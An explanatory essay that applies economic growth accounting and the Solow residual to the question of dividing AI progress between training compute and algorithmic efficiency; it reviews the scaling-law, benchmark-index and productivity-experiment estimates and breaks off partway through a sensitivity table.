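# Growth accounting as a model for dividing AI progress between compute and algorithms

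## What is growth accounting, and what does the Solow residual measure?

Growth accounting is a method in economics for dividing output growth into the part that comes from using more inputs, chiefly labour and capital, and a remainder that comes from everything else. Economists call the remainder the Solow residual, after Robert Solow, who set out the usual way of calculating it in 1957, and they often read it as a measure of technical progress. Robert Barro's *Notes on Growth Accounting* says more cautiously that the residual reflects technological progress "and other elements", which economists have argued about for some seventy years.

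Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) now make a similar calculation. AI systems have improved partly because developers used far more computation to train them and partly because they found better training methods. To separate the two effects, researchers measure the computation, estimate how much improvement it would have brought by itself, and credit the rest to better algorithms. This remainder has much the same status as the Solow residual, and economists' disputes over the residual give some idea of how far to trust it.

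### From a production function to a residual

The calculation starts from a production function, a formula that relates what an economy makes to what it uses:

Y = A·F(K, L)

Here Y is output in a year, valued at constant prices so that inflation does not count as growth. K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, vehicles) and L is hours of work. The function F gives the yield of any combination of capital and labour, and A scales that yield. A equals Y divided by F(K, L), so it is output per unit of combined measured inputs. Economists call it total factor productivity, or TFP.

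Nobody observes A directly, but its growth follows from the growth of the other terms. Taking logarithms of both sides and differentiating with respect to time gives

growth of Y = growth of A + e_K × growth of K + e_L × growth of L

The weights e_K and e_L are output elasticities: the percentage rise in output from a one per cent rise in one input, with the other held fixed. Formally, e_K is the marginal product of capital (the extra output from one more unit) multiplied by K/Y, and e_L is the same thing for labour. The terms in K and L describe movement along the production function, as when a firm buys another loom of a kind it already has. Growth of A describes a shift of the function, so that the same looms and the same hours yield more cloth. Moving the input terms to the other side leaves the Solow residual:

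growth of A = growth of Y − e_K × growth of K − e_L × growth of L

National statistics include growth rates but not elasticities, and economists cannot rerun an economy with one per cent more capital to measure the effect. According to Hulten's (2001) history of the idea, *Total Factor Productivity*, Solow's contribution was to use market prices to find the slope of the production function without having to estimate the function.

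A firm in a competitive market cannot influence the price p at which it sells or the wage w it pays. It gains by adding hours of labour as long as the extra output from an hour is worth more than the wage, so it hires until the two are equal. The marginal product of labour is then w/p. Multiplying this by L/Y gives the elasticity e_L as wL/pY, the wage bill divided by the value of output. This is labour's share of income, which statisticians can look up. By the same reasoning, e_K equals capital's share of income, with the rental price of a machine in place of the wage.

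Constant returns to scale means that doubling every input doubles output. If each input also earns its marginal product, the payments to labour and capital add up to the value of output, so their shares add up to one. Most firms own their machines and pay no visible rent on them, but with constant returns a statistician can give capital whatever share is left after wages. According to Hulten, deriving the residual from the production function does not require constant returns, although many critics think the whole method fails without them. The assumption is needed only to calculate capital's share from what wages leave over, and an independent estimate of the return to capital makes it unnecessary.

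The assumption of competition is harder to drop. If firms charge more than marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, they hire until the marginal product of an hour of labour, valued at marginal cost, equals the wage. The true elasticity is then labour's share multiplied by the ratio of price to marginal cost. With prices 10 per cent above marginal cost, a labour share of 0.6 implies an elasticity of 0.66, so a residual calculated with 0.6 is biased. Hulten, citing work by Robert Hall from 1988, sees no way around this within Solow's approach, because it infers marginal products from prices alone.

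In a simple example, output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 4 per cent and hours worked by 1 per cent. Capital's share of income is 0.3 and labour's is 0.7. Capital therefore contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points of growth, and labour contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. The residual is 3 − 1.2 − 0.7 = 1.1 points.

If the true elasticity of capital were 0.4 and that of labour 0.6, the same data would give a residual of 0.8 per cent. When one input grows much faster than the other, the residual depends heavily on that input's weight.

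The residual's share of growth depends on whether growth is measured in total output or output per hour. In the example, the residual is 1.1 points of the 3 per cent growth in total output, or 37 per cent. Output per hour grew by only 2 per cent, because it excludes growth in hours, so the residual is 55 per cent of that growth. Authors who quote "the share of growth due to technology" do not always say which measure they mean, and the second share is always larger when hours are growing.

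### What Solow and Abramovitz found

In *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957), Solow applied the method to the US private non-farm economy from 1909 to 1949. He needed yearly figures for output per hour, capital per hour and capital's share of income. Capital gave him the most trouble because the statistics recorded the machines that firms owned, whereas output depends on the machines they run. He therefore reduced the capital stock each year by the unemployment rate, as if machines stood idle as often as workers did. This correction is crude, and it made a large difference during the Great Depression.

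For each year, Solow took the growth of output per hour and subtracted capital's share times the growth of capital per hour. He then compounded the remainders into an index of A, which rose from 1 in 1909 to 1.809 in 1949. The index grew by about 1 per cent a year in the first half of the period and about 2 per cent a year in the second.

Meanwhile, output per hour doubled, from 62.3 cents to $1.275. Solow divided the 1949 figure by 1.809 to remove the shift in the production function, which left 70.5 cents. By this calculation, more capital per hour accounts for about 8 cents of the 65-cent gain, roughly one eighth, and technical change accounts for the other seven eighths. A year later, the economist W. P. Hogan found an arithmetic error, and correcting it raised technical change's share to about 90 per cent.

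Solow's figure of seven eighths depends on the order in which he credited capital and technology. He credited capital with what it would have added at the technology of 1909, and technology with everything else, including the extra output that the new capital yielded because technology had improved. If we credit technology first and ask how much it would have added with the capital of 1909, output per hour rises from 62.3 cents to about $1.13, which is 77 per cent of the gain. Both figures come from the same data, and they differ because the effects of capital and technology multiply each other.

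Moses Abramovitz had reached a similar result by an older method in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* (Abramovitz, 1956), which compared the average of the decade 1869–78 with that of 1944–53. Net national product grew about thirteenfold and population more than tripled, so product per head roughly quadrupled. Hours worked per head fell by 6 per cent, because a shorter working week outweighed the growing proportion of people in work, while capital per head tripled. Abramovitz combined hours and capital into one index, with three parts labour to one part capital in line with their shares of income in the 1920s. Inputs per head on this index rose by only 14 per cent, so the productivity of a unit of input must have risen by some 250 per cent.

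Abramovitz was uneasy about the size of that number and tested it. When he used the 1870s instead of the 1920s as the base of the index, inputs per head rose by 44 per cent and productivity by 175 per cent. The results differ because capital became cheaper relative to labour over the period, so prices from late in the period give each additional machine little weight. Solow's procedure reduces this effect, known as the index number problem, by updating the weights every year. Abramovitz judged that the choice of base did not change the main finding, which is fair on his figures, since even the lower estimate attributes most of the growth per head to productivity.

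In an often-quoted sentence, Abramovitz wrote that because economists knew little about why productivity rises, its large share of growth in output per head was "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth, and a sign of where they should look. He also gave reasons to think that his calculation exaggerated this share. Although inputs per head had barely changed, total inputs had nearly quadrupled, and if large economies produce more per unit of input than small ones, some of the measured productivity growth came from that expansion. In logarithms, where the contributions add up, his figures attribute about 90 per cent of growth in output per head to productivity, but just under half of the growth in total output.

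Abramovitz also thought that the conventional measures of input missed a good deal. Hours worked don't reflect workers' age or schooling, and capital measured as buildings, equipment and stocks leaves out spending on health, education and research, much of which is meant to raise later production. Counting such things as inputs would shrink the residual, but he expected "a huge area" to remain.

### What the residual contains

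Solow explicitly used "technical change" as shorthand for any shift in the production function, including the effects of a better-educated workforce or a general slowdown as well as new inventions. Hulten divides what the term covers into wanted components, such as technical and organisational innovation, and unwanted ones, such as measurement errors and omitted variables. Random errors would tend to cancel out, but critics of the statistics believe the errors are systematic.

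A productivity slowdown in the United States shows how little one can learn from the residual alone. Hulten reports Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that TFP in private business grew by 2.1 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973, but by only 0.3 per cent a year from 1973 to 1996. Capital growth slowed only slightly, from 3.8 to 3.5 per cent a year, and labour input grew faster than before. The fall in output growth, from 4.0 to 2.7 per cent a year, therefore appeared as a fall in the residual. Hulten wrote in 2001 that research had never satisfactorily explained the slowdown.

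Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued in 1967 that if the residual reflects ignorance, it should vanish once economists measure inputs properly. They split capital and labour into types, so that a shift from long-lived buildings to short-lived equipment, or towards better-educated workers, counted as growth in inputs. With these and other changes, the residual almost disappeared. Edward Denison replied in 1972 that this result came partly from their choice of years and partly from an adjustment, based on electricity use, for how intensively firms ran their machines. He removed the adjustment, compared their study with his own over the same years, and found a residual far from zero. Denison's estimate of the residual seems to have been better supported, but counting improvements in the quality of inputs as more input, as Jorgenson and Griliches did, became a standard part of growth accounting.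 This method also raises the problem of embodied technical change, which is progress that takes effect only when firms install the new equipment that contains it.

Some economists have split the residual into parts by statistically estimating the whole production function. Hulten cites a 1981 study of the American electrical machinery industry by Prucha and Nadiri, which found that TFP grew by 1.99 per cent a year between 1960 and 1980. They attributed 35 per cent of that growth to technical innovation, 42 per cent to economies of scale and 21 per cent to the costs of adjusting inputs, and left 2 per cent unexplained. Estimates of this kind need many parameters and rest on assumptions of their own, so the exact percentages deserve caution. By these estimates, though, treating the whole residual as technical innovation would have overstated innovation's contribution almost threefold.

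Research spending makes the residual harder to interpret. The measured hours and capital already include the scientists and laboratories that produce inventions. Hulten notes that if firms earned the full social value of their research, the inputs would account for all of its effect and none would appear in the residual. The residual instead captures benefits that spill over to others and improvements that cost nothing. It can therefore be small despite rapid technical change, if that change was fully paid for. Barro adds that growth accounting is most useful when the causes of input growth are largely independent of the causes of technological change.

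Some economists reject growth accounting altogether. Solow himself conceded that it takes a "willing suspension of disbelief" to talk seriously of one production function for a whole economy. In *The Aggregate Production Function*, Felipe and McCombie (2025) complain that economists now use the concept widely and uncritically, although no one has properly answered the old objections to it, many of which concern how to add up different kinds of machines.

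### Neutral and biased change

Writing A in front of F means assuming that an improvement raises output in the same proportion whatever the mix of capital and labour, and whatever the scale. Economists call such change neutral, or Hicks-neutral after John Hicks, who introduced the idea in 1932. Biased change favours some inputs or scales over others. For example, an invention might double what a worker can do but leave machines as they were, or it might help only very large factories.

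Solow tested whether technical change was biased toward capital or labor by plotting the yearly shifts in the production function against capital per hour. He saw no relation between them and concluded that technical change had been neutral on average. The test is weak because it relies on forty annual observations that include a depression and two wars.

A more general formula lets progress act on each input separately: Y = F(a·K, b·L), where a and b measure how effective a unit of capital and a unit of labour have become. If the rest of Solow's assumptions hold, the residual equals capital's share times the growth of a, plus labour's share times the growth of b. Suppose b grows by 2 per cent a year and a stays constant. With a labour share of 0.7, the residual is 1.4 per cent. If the labour share falls to 0.6, the residual falls to 1.2 per cent, even though b is still growing at the same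 rate. Hulten concludes that productivity growth differs from technical change, and that the residual measures productivity growth.

He adds that bias generally makes the result depend on the path an economy takes. A productivity index that starts at 100 may not return to 100 if the economy moves to a new combination of inputs and output and then comes back by another route. In that case, the index does not uniquely identify the level of technology.

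### Training compute and scaling laws

Abramovitz, Solow and Hulten wrote about national economies and did not compare them with machine learning, so applying their work to AI is an analogy, and each part of it needs checking. The analogy requires a few terms from AI.

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means showing the model examples, such as passages of text, and adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. This work is almost entirely multiplication and addition. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single sum or product of two numbers, and call the total the model's training compute. OpenAI put the training compute of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Compute is in one respect a more convenient input than capital, because it has a natural unit, so researchers can add it up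 within a single training run without using prices.

They judge the result by its loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The higher the probability a language model gave to the word that actually came next, the lower its loss. Unlike with economic output, a lower loss is better.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its training compute, its size and the amount of data. In its simplest form it keeps only compute:

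error = a·C^(−α)

C is training compute, and a and α are constants that researchers estimate by training models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. (This a is unrelated to the a in the formula for biased change.) On logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −α. The exponent therefore acts as an output elasticity, because one per cent more compute lowers the error by α per cent. If α were 0.1, for example, doubling compute would cut the error by about 7 per cent, and halving the error would take 2^10, or roughly a thousand, times as much compute. Many fitted curves also include a floor, a level of error that no amount of compute removes, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable.

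The constant a includes everything that affects the error apart from compute, much as A does for output. When researchers find a better algorithm, a falls, and the same compute reaches a lower error. They usually express the gain as the amount of compute saved, or as growth in "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Economists would call an algorithm neutral if it lowers a by the same proportion at every scale, and biased if it changes α, because its advantage then depends on how much compute the developer has.

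Solow's method was practical because he could estimate elasticities from income shares. Under competition, firms pay for labour and capital according to what the last unit of each is worth. The analogy with AI fails here because a reduction in a model's error isn't income, so there is no income share from which to estimate the effect of compute. Researchers have to estimate the exponent on compute from training runs, and any mistake in it also distorts their estimate of algorithmic progress.

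## How is algorithmic progress calculated as a residual?

### Dividing capability by compute

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the conventional model for calculating algorithmic progress as

C = A·T

Here T is training compute (written as C in the scaling law above), C is an index of capability, and A is algorithmic efficiency. They calculate A as C/T, which estimates algorithmic progress as the rise in capability that compute does not explain, "just as TFP is estimated by the Solow residual" in economics.

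The equation needs a special kind of index. If algorithms stood still, C would have to rise in step with compute, so that doubling T doubled C. A model's error does not behave like this, but a scaling law can convert it into something that does. Take error = a·T^(−α), and let a₀ be the value of a for the algorithms of some base year. We can then ask how much compute the base-year algorithms would have needed to reach the error of a newer model. The answer is

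C = (a₀ / error)^(1/α)

C is therefore the effective compute described in the previous section. Dividing it by the compute the developers actually used gives the efficiency gain A.

Suppose α is 0.1, developers triple their training compute in a year, and the error of their best model falls by 20 per cent. Tripling compute alone would have lowered the error by about 10 per cent. A 20 per cent reduction from compute alone would have required 9.3 times as much compute. Effective compute has therefore grown 9.3-fold and actual compute threefold, so A has grown by a factor of 9.3/3, or 3.1.

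In growth rates, the calculation is

growth of A = growth of C − growth of T

This looks like Solow's formula with a weight of one on the only input, but it still depends on the output elasticity α, which was used to construct C.

### Fitting the residual to hundreds of models

Researchers estimate α and the rate of progress together, from a large collection of models built in different years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) did this for programs that classify photographs in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They extended an existing set of 124 models tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and fitted each model's accuracy to its training compute, the number of images in its training set and its year of publication. The coefficient on the year measures improvement over time with compute and data held fixed.

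The coefficient on the natural logarithm of compute was 0.154, and the coefficient on time was 0.159 per year, so one year of progress raised accuracy about as much as multiplying compute by 2.8. Allowing for uncertainty in both coefficients, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months on average, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. They cite no work on growth accounting, but an economist would recognise their model as a production function with a time trend, estimated statistically instead of from income shares.

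Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, carried the approach over to text. They started from a scaling law with separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of training data:

loss = floor + P/N^α + Q/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the quantity of training text, and P, Q, α and β are constants. The term in N is the error that comes from the model being too small, and the term in D is the error that comes from too little text. To bring in progress, they replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with time even if the real ones do not:

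effective N = N·e^(n·t), effective D = D·e^(d·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the rates at which algorithms improve the use of parameters and data, respectively. A better algorithm has the same effect as a larger model and more text. The formula has the same form as the economists' Y = F(a·K, b·L), in which progress multiplies each input separately. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, so algorithms increase effective compute at the rate n + d.

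The researchers gathered more than 400 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, with test results on text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a long-used test collection. About 231 had all the information needed for the analysis. Because several models from one paper may share innovations, the researchers kept at most three per paper for the main analysis. They dropped the floor from their preferred formula because their data could not determine its value, and reported that this made no practical difference to the result.

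They also tried about 90 versions of the formula, judging each by fitting it to all the models but one and predicting the one left out. Their preferred version accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the held-out results. They estimated from it that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold fall each year. When they pooled the ten best-performing versions, the median was 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The choice of formula therefore adds a good deal of uncertainty, even among formulas that fit the data about equally well.

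### From factors to shares

Ho and colleagues then extrapolated their rate over the period from 2014 to 2023. They calculated that algorithmic progress had improved performance as much as increasing compute by a factor of about 22,000 would have. Developers increased actual compute by a factor of about one million over the same period, based on an earlier estimate that training compute doubled every six months. Multiplying the two factors gives growth in effective compute of about 22 billion times.

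The gains from compute and algorithms multiply, so their contributions can be compared using logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The factor of 22,000 from algorithms is 14.4 doublings, and the factor of one million from compute is 19.9. Of the 34.4 doublings in total (the parts are rounded), algorithms supplied 42 per cent and compute 58 per cent. Compute therefore did not matter 45 times as much as algorithms, even though one million is 45 times 22,000. Ho and colleagues describe compute's part as slightly under two thirds, which is a little high on their own figures. Logarithms also avoid the difficulty in Solow's calculation, where capital's share depended on whether he credited it before or after technology.

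The shares depend only on the two doubling times, not on the length of the period. If algorithms double effective compute every 8.4 months and developers double actual compute every 6 months, algorithms account for 42 per cent of the growth in any year. The 95 per cent interval for the algorithmic doubling time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Algorithms' share would be 57 per cent at the lower end and 30 per cent at the upper end, even if the figure for compute were exactly right.

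These percentages are shares of the growth in effective compute, and the split is different for the improvement in the models' predictions. Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 per cent of that improvement to scaling and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms, using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be credited.

The figure of 22,000 is also an extrapolation, and nobody has observed a gain that large. The researchers' data contain no gain of even 10,000, which they think is unsurprising because hardly anyone in 2014 would have used enormous amounts of compute on a language model. Some innovations may also help only at certain scales. In addition, developers adopted better algorithms and larger budgets at the same time, so the data contain few cases in which one changed without the other.

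### A residual measured in working time

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, calculated a residual from a different output, the time professionals take to do their work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed tasks such as revising a financial report or analysing the results of a trial. Merali randomly assigned each participant to a control group without AI or to one of 13 language models, released at different dates and trained with different amounts of compute. Each task paid $15, and good work earned another $15, so participants had a reason to be both quick and careful.

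The calculation has three steps.

1. Merali related the logarithm of the time taken to the release date of the model. Each month of progress cut log time by 0.0069, or 0.083 a year, a reduction of about 8 per cent. This is the total effect of better algorithms and more compute.
2. Merali then replaced the release date with training compute. A tenfold increase in compute cut log time by 0.0608. Compute in the sample grew about 6.1-fold a year, which is 0.79 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so its contribution was 0.79 × 0.0608 = 0.048 a year.
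3. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 0.083 − 0.048 = 0.035.

Merali attributes the remainder to algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include users learning to work with the models, and calls it "effectively the Solow residual of AI production". The procedure follows Solow's closely, except that Merali took the elasticity from an experiment instead of from income shares, as Solow did.

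On the rounded figures, compute accounts for 58 per cent of the gain and algorithms for 42 per cent, which is the split in Merali's discussion. The abstract gives 56 and 44 per cent. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate for compute. The estimate's p-value is about 0.31, which implies a standard error roughly as large as the coefficient. Within about one standard error of the estimate, compute could account for none of the annual gain or for all of it. The second step would also make the residual too small if the newer models in the sample tended to be larger, because some of the benefit of their better algorithms would be counted as an effect of compute.

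The 2024 study of language models also implies a share of 42 per cent, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. The two calculations use different outputs, models and periods, and either share could easily have come out 20 points higher or lower.

### Progress without a unit of output

National accounts measure output as real GDP, which uses prices as weights to add up cars, haircuts and wheat. Real GDP has many faults, but a 3 per cent rise in it can be interpreted without knowing the inputs that produced it. AI has no comparable measure of output. A fall in loss from 3.0 to 2.7 has no market price, and nobody knows whether it is worth more than a fall from 2.0 to 1.8.

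Merali's experiment has a natural unit, minutes, but it covers only one use of the models, and even there the result depends on the choice of output. On the analytical tasks, a tenfold increase in compute raised expert graders' scores for the models' unaided answers by about half a point on a seven-point scale. When people did the same tasks with a model's help, their scores averaged about 4.35 whether the model was weak or strong. If output is the quality of assisted work, there is no growth to divide between compute and algorithms.

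Researchers therefore usually state progress in units of input saved. The transformer is an example. Google researchers introduced this design in 2017, and nearly all large language models have since used it. In their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that switching to a transformer lowered the loss by 4.6 per cent. Their median estimate was that an older design would have needed 7.2 times as much compute to match it, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This compute-equivalent gain equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the average rate, and it is large because the scaling curve is so flat.

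The choice of unit has a large effect on how fast progress seems. In the growth accounting example above, the residual was 1.1 per cent and capital's elasticity was 0.3. An economist could also express this residual as the growth in capital that would have had the same effect, which is 1.1/0.3, or about 3.7 per cent. The same progress then looks more than three times as fast. If the elasticity were 0.1, as in the scaling law with α = 0.1, the figure would be ten times the residual. Rates of algorithmic progress look enormous beside the 1 or 2 per cent a year that economists find for TFP, partly because researchers divide by a small elasticity.

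Dividing by the elasticity also magnifies errors in it. Solow multiplied capital's growth by its elasticity, so an error there affected only the part of growth that he credited to capital. In the AI calculation, the researcher multiplies the whole improvement in performance by 1/α before subtracting anything. Merali's residual can be converted into compute saved in the same way. Dividing 0.035 by 0.0608 gives 0.58 orders of magnitude, so a year of algorithmic progress had the same effect as using about 3.8 times the compute. That is not far from the factor of 2.7 in the language-model study, although the large error in Merali's coefficient carries over in full.

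One clear advantage of measuring by input saved is that the result doesn't depend on the scale used for output, such as loss, the logarithm of loss or a score out of 100. To find how much less compute a newer algorithm needs to match an older model, a researcher only has to know when the two perform equally well.

### An output scale built from benchmarks

Loss also doesn't directly measure what users care about, such as whether a model can solve a problem or write a working program. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, come closer, but each covers only a limited range of difficulty. Weak models score near zero and strong ones near 100 per cent, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to combine many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Anson Ho,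 a lead author of that paper and of the 2024 study of language models, reviewed algorithmic progress as a whole in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (February 2026), written for Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index.

They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Another number for each benchmark sets how steeply scores rise with capability. They fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both of their benchmarks.

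The scale's zero and unit are conventions, like those of degrees Celsius. The researchers set them by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60 and its GPT-5 (2025) has 2.65. The published index uses the same approach with more convenient numbers. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a score of 3 means, and that the index doesn't measure speed or price. GDP uses prices to weight its components, but the index has no prices to use, so splitting a benchmark arbitrarily into two halves would make its questions count twice.

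With an output scale, one can do growth accounting in units of output. The researchers assumed that

capability = k·log T + b

where log is the natural logarithm, k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, which Meta trained in several sizes. Within a family the training recipe stays the same, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average value of k was 0.168. Using it for every model, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier, meaning those that were the most capable when they came out.

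The capability of frontier models grew by about 0.55 a year. Compute supplied 0.25 of that, leaving about 0.30, a little over half, for algorithms and data. At k = 0.168, a gain of 0.25 a year requires compute to grow about 4.5-fold annually, which agrees with the rate of 4 to 5 times a year that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the period since 2010. This agreement suggests that the arithmetic is consistent, but it does not confirm the value of k, because a different k would change both the share credited to compute and the remainder.

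Measured in compute saved, the result is a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, per year. This number is much less certain than the capability gain used to calculate it. Across the three Llama families, estimates of b's growth ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5 per year, while estimates of compute saved ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50. The Llama 2 models gave k = 0.20 and a central estimate of about a factor of 4 per year. The Llama 3.1 models gave k = 0.12 and about a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

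Cunningham and colleagues use the index to quantify their own model. They define C as the exponential of the index and estimate, from data on many AI models, that its elasticity with respect to compute is about 6.5. They acknowledge that this magnitude depends on how they scale capability. If they had divided the index by 6.5 before taking the exponential, the elasticity would have been one, and C = A·T would hold by construction. The index ranks AI models consistently and allows comparison of the gaps between them, but researchers still have to decide how much output a given gap represents.

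### Catching up and moving the frontier

The phrase "compute needed to reach a fixed performance" covers two quantities that can differ. The first, catch-up progress, is how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to equal AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months.

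Frontier progress measures how much more compute older algorithms would have needed to match today's largest and most capable models. Estimating this usually requires extrapolation, because nobody trained the old designs at that scale. If C = A·T held exactly, with the same A for small and large training runs, the two measures would always agree. They differ when an innovation helps large models more than small ones, or the reverse.

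Erdil and Besiroglu showed that the catch-up measure is sensitive to the performance level chosen as the target. In their fitted model, the compute needed to classify 60 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly halved every 7.7 months, compared with 6.7 months for 80 per cent and 0.67 months, or about three weeks, for 88 per cent. An early design can reach an easy target with more compute alone, so algorithms seem to have contributed little, but it may be unable to reach a hard target with any realistic amount, in which case algorithms get nearly all the credit. The 16-month halving time estimated for AlexNet's performance, a fairly easy target by later standards, may therefore be too long.

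With real models the measure can give absurd results. Anson Ho's review gives an example from a method he calls "lines on a graph", in which researchers pick a narrow band of capability and plot the training compute of the models that reach it. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. The two companies had different methods and budgets, but the calculation treats the difference between them as a month of algorithmic progress.

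Another method holds compute fixed and measures how performance changes, which avoids having to predict what a future small model will need. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a wide-ranging multiple-choice exam. Using the relation between compute and MMLU scores among earlier GPT models, Ho's review estimates algorithmic progress at 2 to 5 times a year. This estimate uses only one pair of models and one exam, but it doesn't rely on a statistical model of the whole field, and it gives the same order of magnitude.

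Catch-up progress determines how soon a laboratory with a modest budget can reproduce what the leaders have already done, and some techniques speed this up without moving the frontier. Distillation, for example, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes an existing capability cheaper to reproduce, but the larger model must exist first. Ho and colleagues note that their 2024 study of language models does not show that developers could match today's largest models with tiny ones by applying every modern technique.

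### The range of estimates in 2026

The table restates each estimate as the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance falls each year. The factors for the two studies that reported halving times are converted from those times, and the factor for Merali is converted from the residual.

| Source | Performance measured by | Fall in required compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
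| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | ImageNet accuracy | 2.5× | 1.4× to 10× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4× |
| Merali, 2025 | Time taken on professional tasks | 3.8× | Not calculated |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |

Ho's review for Epoch AI found that published estimates for language models, including their error bars, range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. After a data update, the review's interval for the 2024 study is 1.5 to 64 times, wider than the original paper's. Ho blames the spread mainly on a lack of good data, since companies often do not disclose training compute and few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. Statistical assumptions add to the spread. For example, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that progress could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 study implied.

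Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times. It is higher than most of the central estimates partly because it is meant to cover post-training, the further training that turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant or a model that reasons through problems. The published studies capture little of post-training because developers have released little information about how much compute it uses. Ho presents the guess as a judgement that might change from one day to the next. Seven months later, Cunningham and colleagues listed estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year and used 3 in their own calculation.

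The difference considerably changes the division between compute and algorithms. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithms would supply 42 per cent of the growth in effective compute at 3 times a year and 60 per cent at 10 times a year. Ho's 80 per cent range gives algorithms a share of 32 to 72 per cent, and the full range of published estimates gives 6 to 79 per cent. Ho also observes that models improved in the year before the review without much growth in training compute. In such a year, the share of algorithms would be higher at each of these rates.

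## How much weight should compute get in the calculation?

Every estimate of algorithmic progress depends on a weight for compute, which is how much a model would have improved if its developers had changed only the amount of compute. Solow took his weights from the national accounts, but AI researchers have to estimate theirs. The published values differ enough to double or halve the share of progress attributed to algorithms.

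### Why payments do not supply the weight

Income shares measure elasticities only where firms sell what they make, and nobody sells AI capability by the unit. Revenue is a poor substitute because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, investors' expectations finance AI companies' budgets more than current sales do. The ratio of a company's compute bill to its sales would therefore mostly reflect how optimistic its investors were.

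Spending can still be used to weight the inputs to research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a combination of researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that help with research. Their derivation doesn't need a price for the output. It assumes only that a company minimises its costs, shifting money between inputs until an extra dollar would buy the same amount of research whichever input it went to. Each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity divided by the sum of all the elasticities. Under constant returns to scale that sum is one, so an input's cost share is its elasticity. Constant returns can safely be assumed here because research effort has no natural unit, so one can choose a scale on which doubling every input doubles it. If a company doesn't minimise its costs perfectly, its spending still reflects what its managers believe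 each input is worth.

The same derivation fails for capability, where the inputs are training compute and algorithms. Algorithms have no unit price, and anyone can use a published one for free, so a developer's spending does not show how much algorithms contributed. Researchers therefore take the weight on compute from a scaling law or a regression slope.

### Sensitivity to the exponent

In the scaling law error = a·C^(−α), the weight is the exponent α. Suppose a new algorithm lowers the reducible error, the part above the floor, by 10 per cent. Its compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to rise to do the same:

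gain = 0.9^(−1/α)

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated an exponent of 0.093 from transformers they trained themselves. They compare it with earlier estimates of 0.092 to 0.106 from Porian and colleagues (2024) and 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind. The new algorithm is worth 3.1 times the compute if the exponent is 0.093 and 2.0 times if it is 0.154.

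Both exponents could be right. Gundlach and colleagues used the same tokenizer as Porian and colleagues, and similar data. A tokenizer splits text into the pieces that a model predicts. Hoffmann and colleagues used a different tokenizer and different data. No single exponent applies to a sample of models from many developers, each with its own data and tokenizer.

The choice of exponent matters more for a year's growth than for a single algorithm. In the earlier example, developers tripled their compute and the error of their best model fell by 20 per cent. The table shows how that improvement divides between compute and algorithms under four exponents.

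| Exponent α | Growth in effective compute | Algorithmic progress | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.093 | 11.0× | 3.7× | 54% |
| 0.100 | 9.3× | 3.1× | 51% |
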